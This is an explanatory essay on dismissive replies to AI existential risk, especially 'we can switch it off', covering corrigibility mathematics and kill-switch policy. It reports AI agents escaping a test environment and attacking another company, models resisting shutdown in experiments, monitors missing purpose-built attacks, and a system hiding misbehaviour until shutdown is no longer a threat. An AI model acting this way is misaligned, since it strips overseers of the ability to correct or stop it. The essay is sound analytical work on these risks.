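# Dismissive replies to AI existential risk and how they have been answered

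## What the replies are replying to

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the risk that very capable AI systems cause human extinction, or leave humanity permanently without power over its own future. A world where people live in comfort but can never again overrule the machines also counts. The worry is about as old as the computer. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, predicted in a 1951 lecture in Manchester that machines would at some stage take control. Short answers to the worry are nearly as old, such as switching the machine off, keeping it in a box, or waiting until such AI is closer. An answer like that is a dismissive reply when someone offers it as a reason to stop worrying or talking about the risk.

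Two books are the main statements of the case. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, published *Superintelligence* in 2014. A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every domain that matters, and Bostrom thought existential catastrophe was "a plausible default outcome" of creating one (quoted in *Some economics of artificial superintelligence*, 2025). Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the leading textbook on AI, published *Human Compatible* in 2019. His shortest version of the argument is in a later essay, *If We Succeed* (2022), where he argues that intelligence gives people power over other species, that people are going to build something more intelligent than themselves, and that they will then have to keep power over it forever.

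Bostrom's and Russell's books defend somewhat different claims. The blogger Scott Alexander observed in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) that Russell's claim is much weaker. It requires only that AI keeps improving until it is smarter than people, and that this might be worth worrying about, without any sudden leap in capability or swarms of tiny robots. A reply can therefore refute Bostrom's more dramatic scenarios without refuting Russell's claim.

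### King Midas and the wrong objective

King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold. The wish worked perfectly, so his food, his drink and his family turned to gold too, and he starved. He had asked for something other than what he wanted, and this became clear only once the wish had come true.

An AI system's objective is whatever its behaviour works to achieve, whether its designers wrote it in or the system acquired it in training. Misalignment is a mismatch between that objective and what people want from the system. Engineers usually build a machine that optimises, give it an objective and let it run, a method Russell calls the standard model. Control theory, economics and operations research use much the same method. In 1960, after watching a checkers program outplay the man who wrote it, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that if people cannot effectively interfere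 with a machine once it is running, they had better be sure they gave it the right purpose. A wrong purpose does little harm in a weak machine, because somebody notices, stops the machine and tries again.

Russell imagines asking a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks it induces tumours in every living person, because the fastest route to a cure is to test millions of compounds on everybody at once. Another system, asked to reverse ocean acidification, finds a catalyst that works but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, gives the example of a household robot that is told to make a high-protein dinner, finds no meat in the house and cooks the cat. In each case, the objective leaves out something people care about, and a strong optimiser will push what is left out to an extreme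 if that helps even slightly with what the objective includes.

The obvious way to fix a faulty instruction is to add whatever is missing, which Russell illustrates with a self-driving car. If the car takes literally an instruction to reach the airport as fast as possible, it will drive at 180 miles per hour. With a speed limit added, it will accelerate and brake as hard as it can, swerving through traffic in between. Enough additions eventually produce something like a skilled driver in a bit of a hurry. Engineers can find most of the faults with simulators and test drivers because driving is local, but there is no simulator for a system that acts on the whole world, and perhaps no second try.

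Developers of modern systems mostly do not write out an objective. They reward some behaviour in training, and the system's objective is whatever that training produces. This moves the Midas problem into training without solving it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, a philosopher's critique of the risk argument, retells two small cases. One agent was rewarded for keeping down the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, but in places with plenty of keys it kept collecting them and left the chests shut. The tomato agent's reward was badly chosen, but the chest-opening agent learned the wrong objective from a reasonable reward.

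A more intelligent machine would probably understand what people meant, but it would not necessarily adopt their goals. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, proposed the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. "Intelligence" here means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. In Russell's illustration, making a self-driving car a better driver will not make it refuse addresses divisible by seventeen. A machine could therefore know exactly how much people object to its plan, yet have nothing in its objective that counts their objection against the plan. This requires neither malice nor consciousness. The thesis concerns only what is possible, and whether bad objectives are likely depends on how well training works, which philosophy cannot settle.

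### The coffee robot and instrumental goals

A wrong objective would be an ordinary engineering fault if people could always stop the machine and correct it. Russell doubts that they could, and gives the example of a robot whose only objective is to fetch the coffee. The robot fails if somebody switches it off on the way, or as Russell puts it, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." A robot intelligent enough to work this out has a reason to disable the switch, even if nobody built in a survival instinct or a fear of death.

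Staying switched on is an instrumental goal, one that an agent (a system that takes actions of its own) pursues because it helps with almost any objective. Bostrom adds another instrumental goal that bears directly on Midas, which is keeping the present objective unchanged. A system given a new objective will stop working for the old one, so a correction is a loss by the old objective's standard, even if everyone else would call it a repair. Money, computing power and knowledge are also useful for almost any objective. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* points out that a rational system will acquire resources by the most efficient means available, which may be bad for people.

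Russell and Bostrom differ on how strong these reasons are. Russell wrote in Scientific American that the coffee robot would have "a strong incentive" to disable its off switch, or even to exterminate anyone who might interfere. Bostrom, more carefully, claims only that an agent whose goal extends some way into the future would, under a fairly wide range of conditions, care about its own survival "to some degree". That degree may be small. If the robot loses little when the coffee is late, or has other objectives that weigh against violence, those considerations could easily outweigh its reason to resist. Russell's version is more memorable, but his example doesn't support so strong a claim.

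### The argument in six steps

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divided the case into six premises. In slightly plainer words they come to this:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that are powerful enough to matter and that act on plans of their own.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. Building such systems with the right objectives will be much harder than building misaligned ones that still look attractive enough to use.
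4. Some of the misaligned systems will seek power over people, because power is useful for what they are trying to achieve.
5. This will grow until humanity as a whole has lost its power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

The risk does not strictly require full superintelligence, since many less capable systems might be enough. It does not require violence either. Russell describes a machine whose objective is to cut energy use and which gradually persuades people to have fewer children, and eventually none.

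Carlsmith gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones hold, then multiplied the probabilities. In April 2021, this produced an estimate of roughly 5% for a catastrophe of this kind by 2070.

If every step has a 60% probability, the overall probability is slightly under 5%. Someone can therefore think each step is more likely than not and still expect no catastrophe. Lowering one step from 60% to 30% halves the total to a little over 2%, but few people would consider a 2% chance of human extinction low enough to stop worrying.

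The most serious recent criticism targets step 4. Thorstad grants that power would help with a great many goals. It is a stronger claim that many intelligent agents would pursue power, and a much stronger one that they would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Only this last claim leads to steps 5 and 6. Thorstad would find money useful, but he would not rob a bank even if he were sure to get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Misalignment alone is not enough to establish the last claim. A system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned but not a serious worry. The argument requires a system that gives far too little weight to avoiding human disempowerment, or one whose other goals can grow large enough to outweigh it.

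According to *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), nobody has yet satisfactorily formalized, let alone formally proved, the general claim that agents with very different objectives would all have reason to seek power. The paper argues that critics have found a lack of support for the claim, not evidence that it is false.

As evidence for the other side, Thorstad told GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to suppose that it was superintelligent and had the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This counts against the idea that a machine would be too literal-minded to understand an instruction, and makes that part of Russell's cancer story less plausible now. It is weaker evidence about objectives, because a system can answer an ethics question well and still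 act differently when a task gives it reason to. The bank example has a similar weakness, because Thorstad leaves the money alone out of decent values, and step 3 puts in doubt whether training reliably produces them.

The modest version of step 4 is no longer only a thought experiment. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents in its tests had escaped an isolated environment and attacked another company's systems, and outside investigators saw the pursuit of instrumental goals in the agents' behavior. This falls far short of the disempowerment of humanity, and the argument for the catastrophic version still rests on extrapolation.

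### Sorting the replies, and judging them

Chapter 6 of Russell's *Human Compatible* sorts replies to this argument into three kinds. The first, denial, is that there is no real problem because superhuman AI is impossible, too far off to matter, or frightening only to people who do not understand it. The second, deflection, is to accept the problem but argue against doing anything about it, on the grounds that nobody can control research, that AI also has benefits, or that it is best not to mention the risks. The third is to propose an easy fix that begins "can't we just": switch it off, put it in a box, work in human-machine teams, merge with the machines, or leave out the dangerous goals. The categories are not strict, and *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, a magazine version of the chapter, treats switching off as a form of denial. Russell was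 harsh on all of these replies and wrote that he had "yet to see" a reasonable objection to the view that badly designed superintelligent machines would be a serious risk.

To judge whether a reply is right, rather than just classify it, it helps to ask first whether it makes at least one of the argument's six steps less likely. One remark in Russell's collection is that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world. This is true, but it makes none of the steps less likely, since nobody proposed that arithmetic leads to power.

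A reply that does address the argument may hold for today's systems but fail for much more capable ones. For example, test drivers who are ready to grab the wheel are a good safeguard against a self-driving car's faults, but a poor one against a system that can anticipate what they will do. How far a safeguard's current success carries over to more capable systems depends on whether it relies on the machine being less capable than the people in charge of it.

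A reply may remove the risk, or only reduce or postpone it. Carlsmith's estimate covers the period up to 2070, so somebody who expects step 1 to take until 2100 will get a much lower number without having learned anything reassuring about steps 3 to 6. Delay can be valuable if people use the time, and reduction is valuable in any case, but neither is a reason to drop the subject, which is what a dismissive reply is supposed to provide.

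A careless reply can still contain some truth. Russell allowed that some of the easy fixes come closer, "perhaps by accident", to the real nature of the problem. He rejected the reassurance that a brilliant machine would never do anything as stupid as ignore obvious human displeasure, but he saw a clue in why people find that stupid. They care what others want and know that they do not fully know it, and Russell proposed building machines with both traits. Slate Star Codex praised his use of well-placed metaphors to dismiss arguments, but a rebuttal of this kind can also be careless, because it can defeat a badly worded reply without addressing a better version of it.

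## "We can just switch it off", from Turing in 1951 to today's agents

In Russell's experience, the most common reply among AI researchers is that people can always just switch the machine off. It is also one of the oldest. Turing raised it in 1951 but did not find it reassuring.

Turing (1951) argued in *Can digital computers think?*, a BBC radio talk of 15 May, that a big enough computer with the right program could behave like a brain. He granted that people who opposed the idea simply because they disliked it had something to dislike, since a thinking machine might think better than they do. Even if people could keep such machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", they would feel "greatly humbled" as a species. Turing added that pigs or rats might overtake humanity too, but people have lived with both for a long time without seeing them get much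 cleverer. He thought the danger from machines was closer, and that if it came at all it would almost certainly come within a thousand years.

Russell quotes this passage as a sign that Turing had little faith in the off switch, but that reads slightly too much into it. In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing mentions the switch only in an "even if" clause and never discusses whether it would work. His worry in that passage is mostly humiliation, which a switch would not relieve. Elsewhere in the talk, though, he gives a reason for doubt. He thought people should not always expect to know what a computer is going to do, just as a gardener can grow a plant from a seed without understanding germination. If so, they may have trouble recognising the "strategic moments" to turn it off.

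Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, described a popular belief that a machine built by people must stay subject to them, so that they can interfere with it whenever they like. He wanted this belief "rejected in its entirety" because a machine can act faster than people can respond. A driver, for example, may hit a wall before he can react and brake. To stop a machine, a person needs a working switch and needs to know when to use it, and a fast machine can finish the damage before he knows. Wiener compared this to a nervous disease in which the patient's muscles are sound but he cannot stand up because he cannot feel where his limbs are.

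His best example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. Unsaleable bottles bankrupt the owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The factory ruins him even though its switch works, it doesn't resist being turned off, and it isn't cleverer than he is, because production runs ahead of what he knows.

### The chess robot and the Go champion

Wiener's machines did nothing to protect themselves. The idea that a machine might resist being switched off is most familiar from the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argued in *The basic AI drives* (2008) that goal-directed systems will tend to protect themselves from harm, whatever their goals. In the accompanying conference talk, *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), which followed a talk on military robots, he used a chess robot as his example because nobody thinks of one as dangerous.

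*Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) uses the chess robot to answer roboticists who tell nervous onlookers "We can always unplug it!" A robot can't play chess once it is unplugged, so it has the same reason to resist as Russell's coffee robot. If it expects the roboticist to keep trying, it also has a reason to kill the roboticist, since its objective doesn't penalize murder. Omohundro had expected people to accept the point and start designing systems with it in mind. Instead, he recalled in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), some audience members stood up, red in the face, to object.

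They had grounds to object. The conclusion follows only for a robot whose goal covers all the chess it will ever play, not just the current game. The robot must also have a model of the world that includes plugs and roboticists, and some way of acting on them. Ordinary chess programs have none of this. They have played better than any human for decades, and nobody has ever had trouble turning one off. Omohundro was imagining a general planner with chess as its objective, so his example supports a narrower claim than it seems to. A machine might gain power over its switch if it is a good planner with access to the world, but not just by being brilliant at one task.

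Russell's 2019 version is about that kind of planner. A superintelligent machine, he writes, "will already have thought of that possibility and taken steps to prevent it." He compares the reply to saying that one can beat AlphaGo, the program that had defeated the world's best Go players, "just by putting stones on the right squares." That advice is correct but worthless, because the difficulty is in working out which squares are right.

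### Schmidt and the plug

The best-known person to express confidence that people could switch off a dangerous AI was Eric Schmidt, who had run Google for a decade and in 2016 was executive chairman of its parent company, Alphabet. At a conference in Stockholm that year, someone asked him about Stephen Hawking's and Elon Musk's warnings about AI. According to Business Insider's *Eric Schmidt dismissed the AI fears raised by Stephen Hawking*, he replied, "don't you think the humans would notice this, and start turning off the computers?" He then described an AI moving from one computer to the next while people raced to shut them all down, until they reached the last computer and could not turn it off. He called this a movie and said the present state of the earth did not support it.

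He was more measured in print. Schmidt and Thrun (2016), in *Let's Stop Freaking Out About Artificial Intelligence*, called the doomsday scenarios worth "thoughtful consideration" and mentioned that Google was researching how to ensure people can interrupt an AI system whenever they need to. There would be little need for that research if people could be relied on to notice a problem and switch the system off.

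By December 2024 Schmidt sounded different. He told ABC News that once a system can improve itself, "we need to seriously think about unplugging it", and that people have to ensure the AI cannot counteract the attempt. "In theory, we better have somebody with the hand on the plug, metaphorically," he added (Confino, 2024, *Ex–Google CEO Eric Schmidt warns that when AI starts to self-improve*). A year later, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Warns AI Could Think For Itself* (2025), he told a Harvard audience that AI would be able to learn from itself within four years, and called for limits on that kind of learning.

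Schmidt never abandoned the idea of unplugging AI, but he stopped assuming that somebody would be there to do it. In 2016 he predicted that people would, and in 2024 he said that somebody should take on the job. The older, more confident version is still in use. In September 2026, *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026) quoted President Trump's assurance that people will "always have something to stop them".

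### Four things that have to go right

Schmidt's 2016 version goes straight from noticing a problem to turning the system off. In practice, somebody has to notice in time, the people with authority have to agree to act, the stop has to reach every running copy, and those who order it have to be willing to accept the consequences. The plan fails if any one of these steps fails, which can happen even if the machine doesn't resist.

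**Noticing in time.** In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI has since overhauled its monitoring, and Scribner reports its claim that the current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This implies that, as in the bottle factory example, there was a period when somebody could have stopped the agents but nobody knew to do it, though here it lasted more than a day rather than six months.

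Under OpenAI's new procedure, one AI system reads the notes in which an agent works out its next step, and alerts staff when something looks dangerous. Staff must pause the agent unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. This is a sensible default, since the agent is paused when staff are unsure. The company's eventual goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which would meet Wiener's point about speed by taking people out of the decision. But it would then no longer be quite true that *we* can switch it off, because another machine would do it, and we would have to ask whether we can rely on that machine.

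Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, tested AI monitors on 40 specially designed simulated attacks, giving them ten tries at each. The monitors missed 20 of the attacks on every try and caught only 8 on every try. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which the company has since patched. Because the 40 attacks were purpose-built, the results don't show that half of all everyday misbehaviour goes undetected. But the "switch it off" reply is supposed to cover a system that is trying not to be noticed, and purpose-built attacks are a fair test of that case.

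People can notice that something is wrong without knowing what it is, which makes it harder to agree on a response. In October 2025, *Infinite Potential*, from the think tank RAND, described an exercise in which participants played the senior committee of the US National Security Council during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of the main lessons was that they needed to establish who or what was behind the attack before they could shape an international response. This is plausible, because an attack by a runaway system may look much like an attack by a hostile government, and the right response to one could be disastrous for the other.

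An AI system may also be able to persuade its operators to delay switching it off, without interfering with the switch itself. In *If AI attempts to take over world*, Williams (2025) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, expects AI to become more and more skilled at persuasion and thinks people may not be ready for it.

Law can settle part of this in advance by deciding who may order a stop and requiring a way to carry it out. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that a human overseer can halt them with a stop button or something similar. The Act classifies systems as high-risk largely by their use, such as sorting job applicants or scoring credit, and much less by their capability. A stop button on a recruitment tool is useful, but it has little to do with existential risk.

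A bill in the US Congress comes closer. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), companies would have to keep the ability to stop their most powerful systems and report serious incidents within 15 days. The Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or a shutdown, after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. The bill covers a system if the computing used to train it cost more than $100 million and an operator offering it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. In late November the bill was still in committee, and Lieu hoped to pass it before the end of the current Congress.

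The bill would probably not have covered the incident that prompted it. It applies to systems that a company offers to others and to incidents outside structured testing, but the July breach began inside a test of a model that OpenAI had not released. The revenue condition also looks odd because, read literally, it would exclude a model in its first months on sale, when people know least about it. Fifteen days is also a long time when the useful warning of a breach would have come about a day ahead.

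Off switches for AI systems are mostly voluntary for now. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the BBC in September 2026 that many companies, including his own, have some means of switching their systems off (Anadolu Ajansı, *Anthropic'in kurucu ortağından "acil kapatma düğmesinin" zorunlu hale gelebileceği mesajı*). In the same interview, he suggested that lawmakers may have to decide whether to make such switches compulsory and open to outside checks (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Jack Clark*). This is a fair point against his own industry, because outsiders have no good way to tell whether a switch they have never seen used will work.

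A large AI system has no single off switch. Vox points out that Claude and ChatGPT already run across many data centres, and that stopping a rogue system which had spread through them might require shutting down large parts of the internet. If the company that runs a model also controls all the computers it runs on, it can still shut down every copy, though with some difficulty. It can't do that once it has published the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anybody can then download them and run the model on their own machines. Neither the company nor any one government can recall those copies.

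Copying has limits too. Weights on a disk do nothing until they are run, and running a large model takes expensive chips and electricity that somebody has to supply. Administrators tend to notice a sudden heavy load on their servers. A runaway system would need to find hardware and keep it, which would give people a chance to cut it off.

Tools for stopping individual AI agents already exist. Scribner describes a product from the software firm MuleSoft that lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account by blocking the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it, which may well be true of the ordinary business agents the product is sold for. On a larger scale, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed in 2024 that advanced AI chips should run only with a valid licence,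 so that withdrawing the licence would stop the chip. Versions of this technology exist, but engineers would have to harden them against determined attempts to bypass them. Countries would also have to agree to build them into every cutting-edge chip, because a chip that could run without a licence in even one country would leave a gap in the scheme.

In a November 2025 paper, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, examined three ways the United States might respond to a rogue AI system that had already spread around the world. It could set off a nuclear weapon high above the earth so that the electromagnetic pulse disabled electronics below, shut down the global internet, or send specialised AI systems after the rogue one. According to the summary in Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), none of these is a reliable solution. They would do enormous collateral damage, the attempt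 could provoke nuclear retaliation, and the internet's distributed design makes a complete shutdown nearly impossible.

This study supports only a narrow case against the off switch. Vermeer deliberately considered only measures with worldwide reach that one country could take alone at short notice. The paper is strong evidence that switching off is a very bad plan once a system has spread everywhere, which is, if anything, a reason to stop it early. It is no evidence that a company would fail to stop a system still running in its own buildings.

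Stopping a test run wastes some computing time, but stopping a service that thousands of firms use every day would disrupt their work. The more they depend on it, the surer everybody will want to be that a shutdown is necessary before ordering one. Being sure takes time, and the machines Wiener described act too fast to allow it. False alarms make this worse, since each one costs money and makes the next alarm easier to dismiss.

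Fines in the AI Kill Switch Act reach $20 million a day for a company that defies an emergency order. A system that earns more than $7.3 billion a year brings in more than that each day, so a company that looked only at revenue would lose more by obeying the order than by paying the fine. Few companies would look only at revenue in an obvious catastrophe, but the alarms that matter most are the early ones, which are rarely obvious. This is a reason to want partial stops that sacrifice little revenue. An operator who can pause one suspicious agent, or slow a system down during an investigation, will act on much weaker evidence than one who can only turn everything off.

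### Does the Go comparison hold?

These difficulties would exist even if no machine ever tried to protect itself. Russell argues that a capable one would, and there is now some evidence on this. *AI Shows Evidence Of Self-Preservation Behavior* (Clarke, 2025) summarises controlled experiments in which some advanced models resisted or interfered with shutdown, even when explicitly instructed to allow it. Researchers disagree about whether this is the self-protection that Omohundro and Russell predicted, or a result of contrived scenarios, unclear instructions and training that rewards finishing the task. The second explanation would make the behaviour easier to fix but not harmless, since the system would still have blocked its shutdown.

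That is far from being unable to switch a system off, and the AlphaGo comparison understates the difference. AlphaGo could beat the best human players at Go, but anyone in the server room could have ended the game by pulling out a cable, and nothing AlphaGo had learned about Go would have helped it prevent that. Russell's comparison works only if the machine is also trying to avoid being switched off, and is far better at this than the people trying to switch it off.

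*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) lays out the usual case for the risk in steps. A misaligned system may resist when people try to correct it or shut it down, but regaining control becomes "virtually impossible" only at the last step, which assumes that the system has already improved itself into a superintelligence. If that assumption holds, Russell is right almost by definition, since a system that outplans people at everything also outplans them about the switch. Defenders of the reply can still say that people will meet many weaker systems first and can stop those.

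A better comparison is a handicap game of Go, in which the weaker player starts with several stones already on the board and, with enough of them, will win. People start with large advantages over a machine. They own the data centres, they can stop a system and restart it from a saved copy, and they can run the same test on it a thousand times without it remembering any of them. Nobody knows how much cleverer than people a machine would have to be to overcome these advantages. But people are also giving some of them up. AlphaGo could only name a move, whereas an agent may have an email account, a budget and permission to run code overnight with nobody watching, all of which it could use to resist being shut down.

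Some rebuttals make much stronger claims than Russell's. Dev Nag, who founded a company that sells AI agents, told Williams that building in shutdown mechanisms "teaches these systems how to resist them", much as a virus mutates against a vaccine. But a virus adapts because the survivors reproduce, whereas a model learns nothing from being switched off. Developers could accidentally teach a model to resist if it got less reward when it was stopped during training than when it avoided the stop, but that would be a fault in the training rather than a consequence of having a switch.

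The reply is strongest while systems are capable enough to misbehave noticeably but too weak to get away with it. That seems to be the situation in late 2026. Researchers have seen models interfere with shutdown in tests, where it did little damage, and OpenAI rebuilt its monitoring after the events of July, although those events harmed another company. This period may also end without warning. A system that understood that misbehaviour leads to shutdown would have a reason to behave well until shutdown was no longer a threat, and until then it would look just like a safe system.

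## Building a machine that accepts being switched off: the mathematics since 2015

Monitors, stop buttons and licences act on a machine from outside. Since 2015 a small group of researchers has tried the more ambitious approach of designing a machine that has no incentive to interfere with its off switch. If that worked, the reply "we can just switch it off" would be true by design, however clever the machine became.

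Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, called a system corrigible if it cooperates when the people responsible for it try to correct it or shut it down. Such a system also must not deceive its programmers, should repair a broken shutdown button or at least report it, and must make sure that people can shut down any further systems it builds. They studied the shutdown button because shutdown is the crudest form of correction, and so shows the difficulties of correction in a simple case. They did not plan to install one in a real machine.

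### Paying a machine to stop

An obvious idea is to reward the machine for shutting down when somebody presses the button. Soares and colleagues modelled this in three steps. The agent acts, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. If they press it, the agent gets a reward for stopping. Otherwise, it gets the reward for its ordinary work. They proved that the reward for stopping causes trouble if it is too low or too high.

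Suppose an agent expects 100 points from its work and sees an even chance that somebody will press its off button. If it gets 20 points for stopping, it can expect an average of 60 by leaving the button alone. Blocking the button would use up 5 points but leave it with 95, so the agent blocks it. If it gets 150 points for stopping, leaving the button alone is worth 125 on average, and the agent does better by getting somebody to press it. An agent that cannot reach its own button might do something alarming on purpose so that somebody else presses it. Stopping must be worth exactly 100 points for the agent to have no reason to interfere either way.

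The reward for stopping has to be adjusted continually, because the value of carrying on keeps changing. An agent that starts out evenly balanced between the two and then wins the lottery has a lot to lose by stopping. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined somebody holding a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. A very intelligent AI would only need to take control of the detonator or the person too, so Armstrong asked what would happen if it were indifferent to the detonation instead. In the version that Soares and colleagues analysed, the reward for stopping includes a correction that keeps it equal to what the agent expects if nobody presses the button. They proved that such an agent stops when somebody presses the button, and that it will not give up anything, however small, to make a press more or less likely.

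But the same correction causes new problems. Suppose the agent is writing control software for heavy machinery on a building site, and making the machinery obey the shutdown button takes a little extra work. The agent has no reason to do that work, however dangerous the machinery would be if it kept running, because the correction makes up for any loss the agent would suffer after the button is pressed.

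The other problem is that the agent can gain by pressing its own button. Suppose it gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the agent's expected score when the button isn't pressed rises to 10. The correction gives it 10 for tails as well, so building the arm doubles its expected score. This is harmless with a coin, but an agent with more at stake would have a reason to get itself shut down whenever its luck was bad, and to stop people from shutting it down when its luck was good.

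Soares and colleagues also considered adding penalties for deceiving people or blocking the button. They thought the penalties would mostly give the agent a reason to look for kinds of deception they didn't cover. They compared this approach to building a cooling device into a toaster that burns the bread, to counteract the heat. They left the problem "wide-open".

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) later turned one of these failures into a proposal to build an AI whose only final goal is to be shut down, and which does useful work as a means to that end. If it became capable of escaping control, it would use that ability to shut itself down, which would at least warn its developers. The obvious danger, as in the 150-point example, is that the AI would threaten people until they shut it down. They argue that designers can deal with this danger, and the proposal depends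 heavily on whether they are right.

### The off-switch game

For the agents in these examples, pressing the button just changes the score. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) starts from the idea that a press is also information. If a robot is meant to serve a person but doesn't know exactly what she wants, her reaching for the switch is evidence that it was about to do something bad for her.

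Their off-switch game is a model of a machine choosing whether to leave its own off switch in human hands. The robot has one action in mind. Call the action's value to the person U, which is negative if the action would harm her. The robot doesn't know U, but it assigns probabilities to the possible values. It can do one of these things:

- Act at once and bypass the person. This is worth E[U], the average of U over the robot's beliefs.
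- Switch itself off. This is worth 0.
- Propose the action and wait. A person who knows U and chooses well will allow the action if U is positive and press the switch if U is negative, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)].

Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0. The same is true of their averages, so waiting is never worse than acting or switching off, and it is better than both if the robot thinks U could be positive or negative. The robot leaves the switch alone because the person's decision is reliable advice about the one thing it is trying to achieve, and waiting for it loses nothing. It does not need any built-in obedience.

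Suppose the robot thinks U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the person stops the harmful action. The working switch is worth the difference, 4 points, to the robot. This advantage shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. At 99% confidence that U is +10, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.9, and a robot that is completely certain gains nothing by waiting.

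People make mistakes, though. If the person makes the wrong choice 10% of the time, she allows a good action only nine times in ten and lets a bad one through one time in ten, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 9 − 0.4 × 1 = 5. That still beats acting. But if p is the probability that the robot gives to +10, acting is worth 20p − 10 and waiting is worth 10p − 1, so the robot does better by ignoring the person once p is above 0.9. In general, when the stakes are equal on both sides, the robot overrides the person once it is more likely to be right than she is.

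People would sometimes want a machine to ignore its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a lone toddler to preschool, where an off switch would be a bad idea.

The 90% threshold also assumes that the good and bad outcomes are equally large. If the bad outcome were −1,000 rather than −10, the same robot would have to be about 99.9% sure before ignoring the same fallible person became the better choice, and below about 92% it would do best to switch itself off. A machine that gave catastrophes their proper weight would therefore defer at much higher levels of confidence than the simple example suggests, but only if it recognised the outcome as a catastrophe.

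The paper's own model of human error is gentler than a flat 10%. The person mostly errs when little is at stake, and the robot's beliefs about U form a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting is then

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C),

where π′ measures how steeply the chance that the person allows the action rises with its value to her, and Pr(C) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot waits if Δ is positive. Uncertainty favours waiting if the person's decisions follow her interests, and a strong opinion in the robot, combined with a good chance that she will overrule it, favours going ahead without her. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended this to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and found that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proved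 that, with an imperfectly rational person, a robot must have some uncertainty if it is to leave the switch alone.

Designers can't simply make the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what the person wants can't find anything worth proposing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that uncertainty beyond what the evidence supports makes the robot less useful, and that the loss is larger when it has more actions to choose from. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a follow-up by Milli, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell with a similar trade-off. When people are not perfectly rational, a robot that acts on what it infers they want can serve them better than one that follows their orders literally, so a company that judged the two only by results might well sell the less obedient one.

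### Sure of itself and wrong

Overriding the person at 90% confidence is reasonable if the robot's confidence is justified. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, asked what happens if it comes from a programming mistake. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the off-switch game, in which a machine works out a person's goals from what she does.)

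In Carey's main example, a machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on something that only the person knows. There is a one in ten chance that the programmers have made a sign error in the machine's reward, so that it counts −50 as +54. The faulty machine takes the risky action whatever the person tells it, and if she then orders it to shut down, it carries on because it calculates that her order must be a mistake. This leads to the −50 outcome 5% of the time, which lowers her average result by 2.5 points. No outcome is worth more than 2, so she loses on average whatever she does.

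If the programmers instead build in the shutdown command separately from the reward, she can gain 0.9 points on average by ordering the safe action and shutting the machine down if it disobeys. Even this fails if the faulty machine can avoid the situation in which the command works.

This objection is serious because people want an off switch mainly in case the designers have made a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' theorem assumes that the designers got the machine's beliefs right. Carey recommended a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that works even if much of the rest of the system is wrong. But the machine would also need to have no reason to remove the module, which is the problem Soares and colleagues left open. Carey thought such a system was feasible but did not build one.

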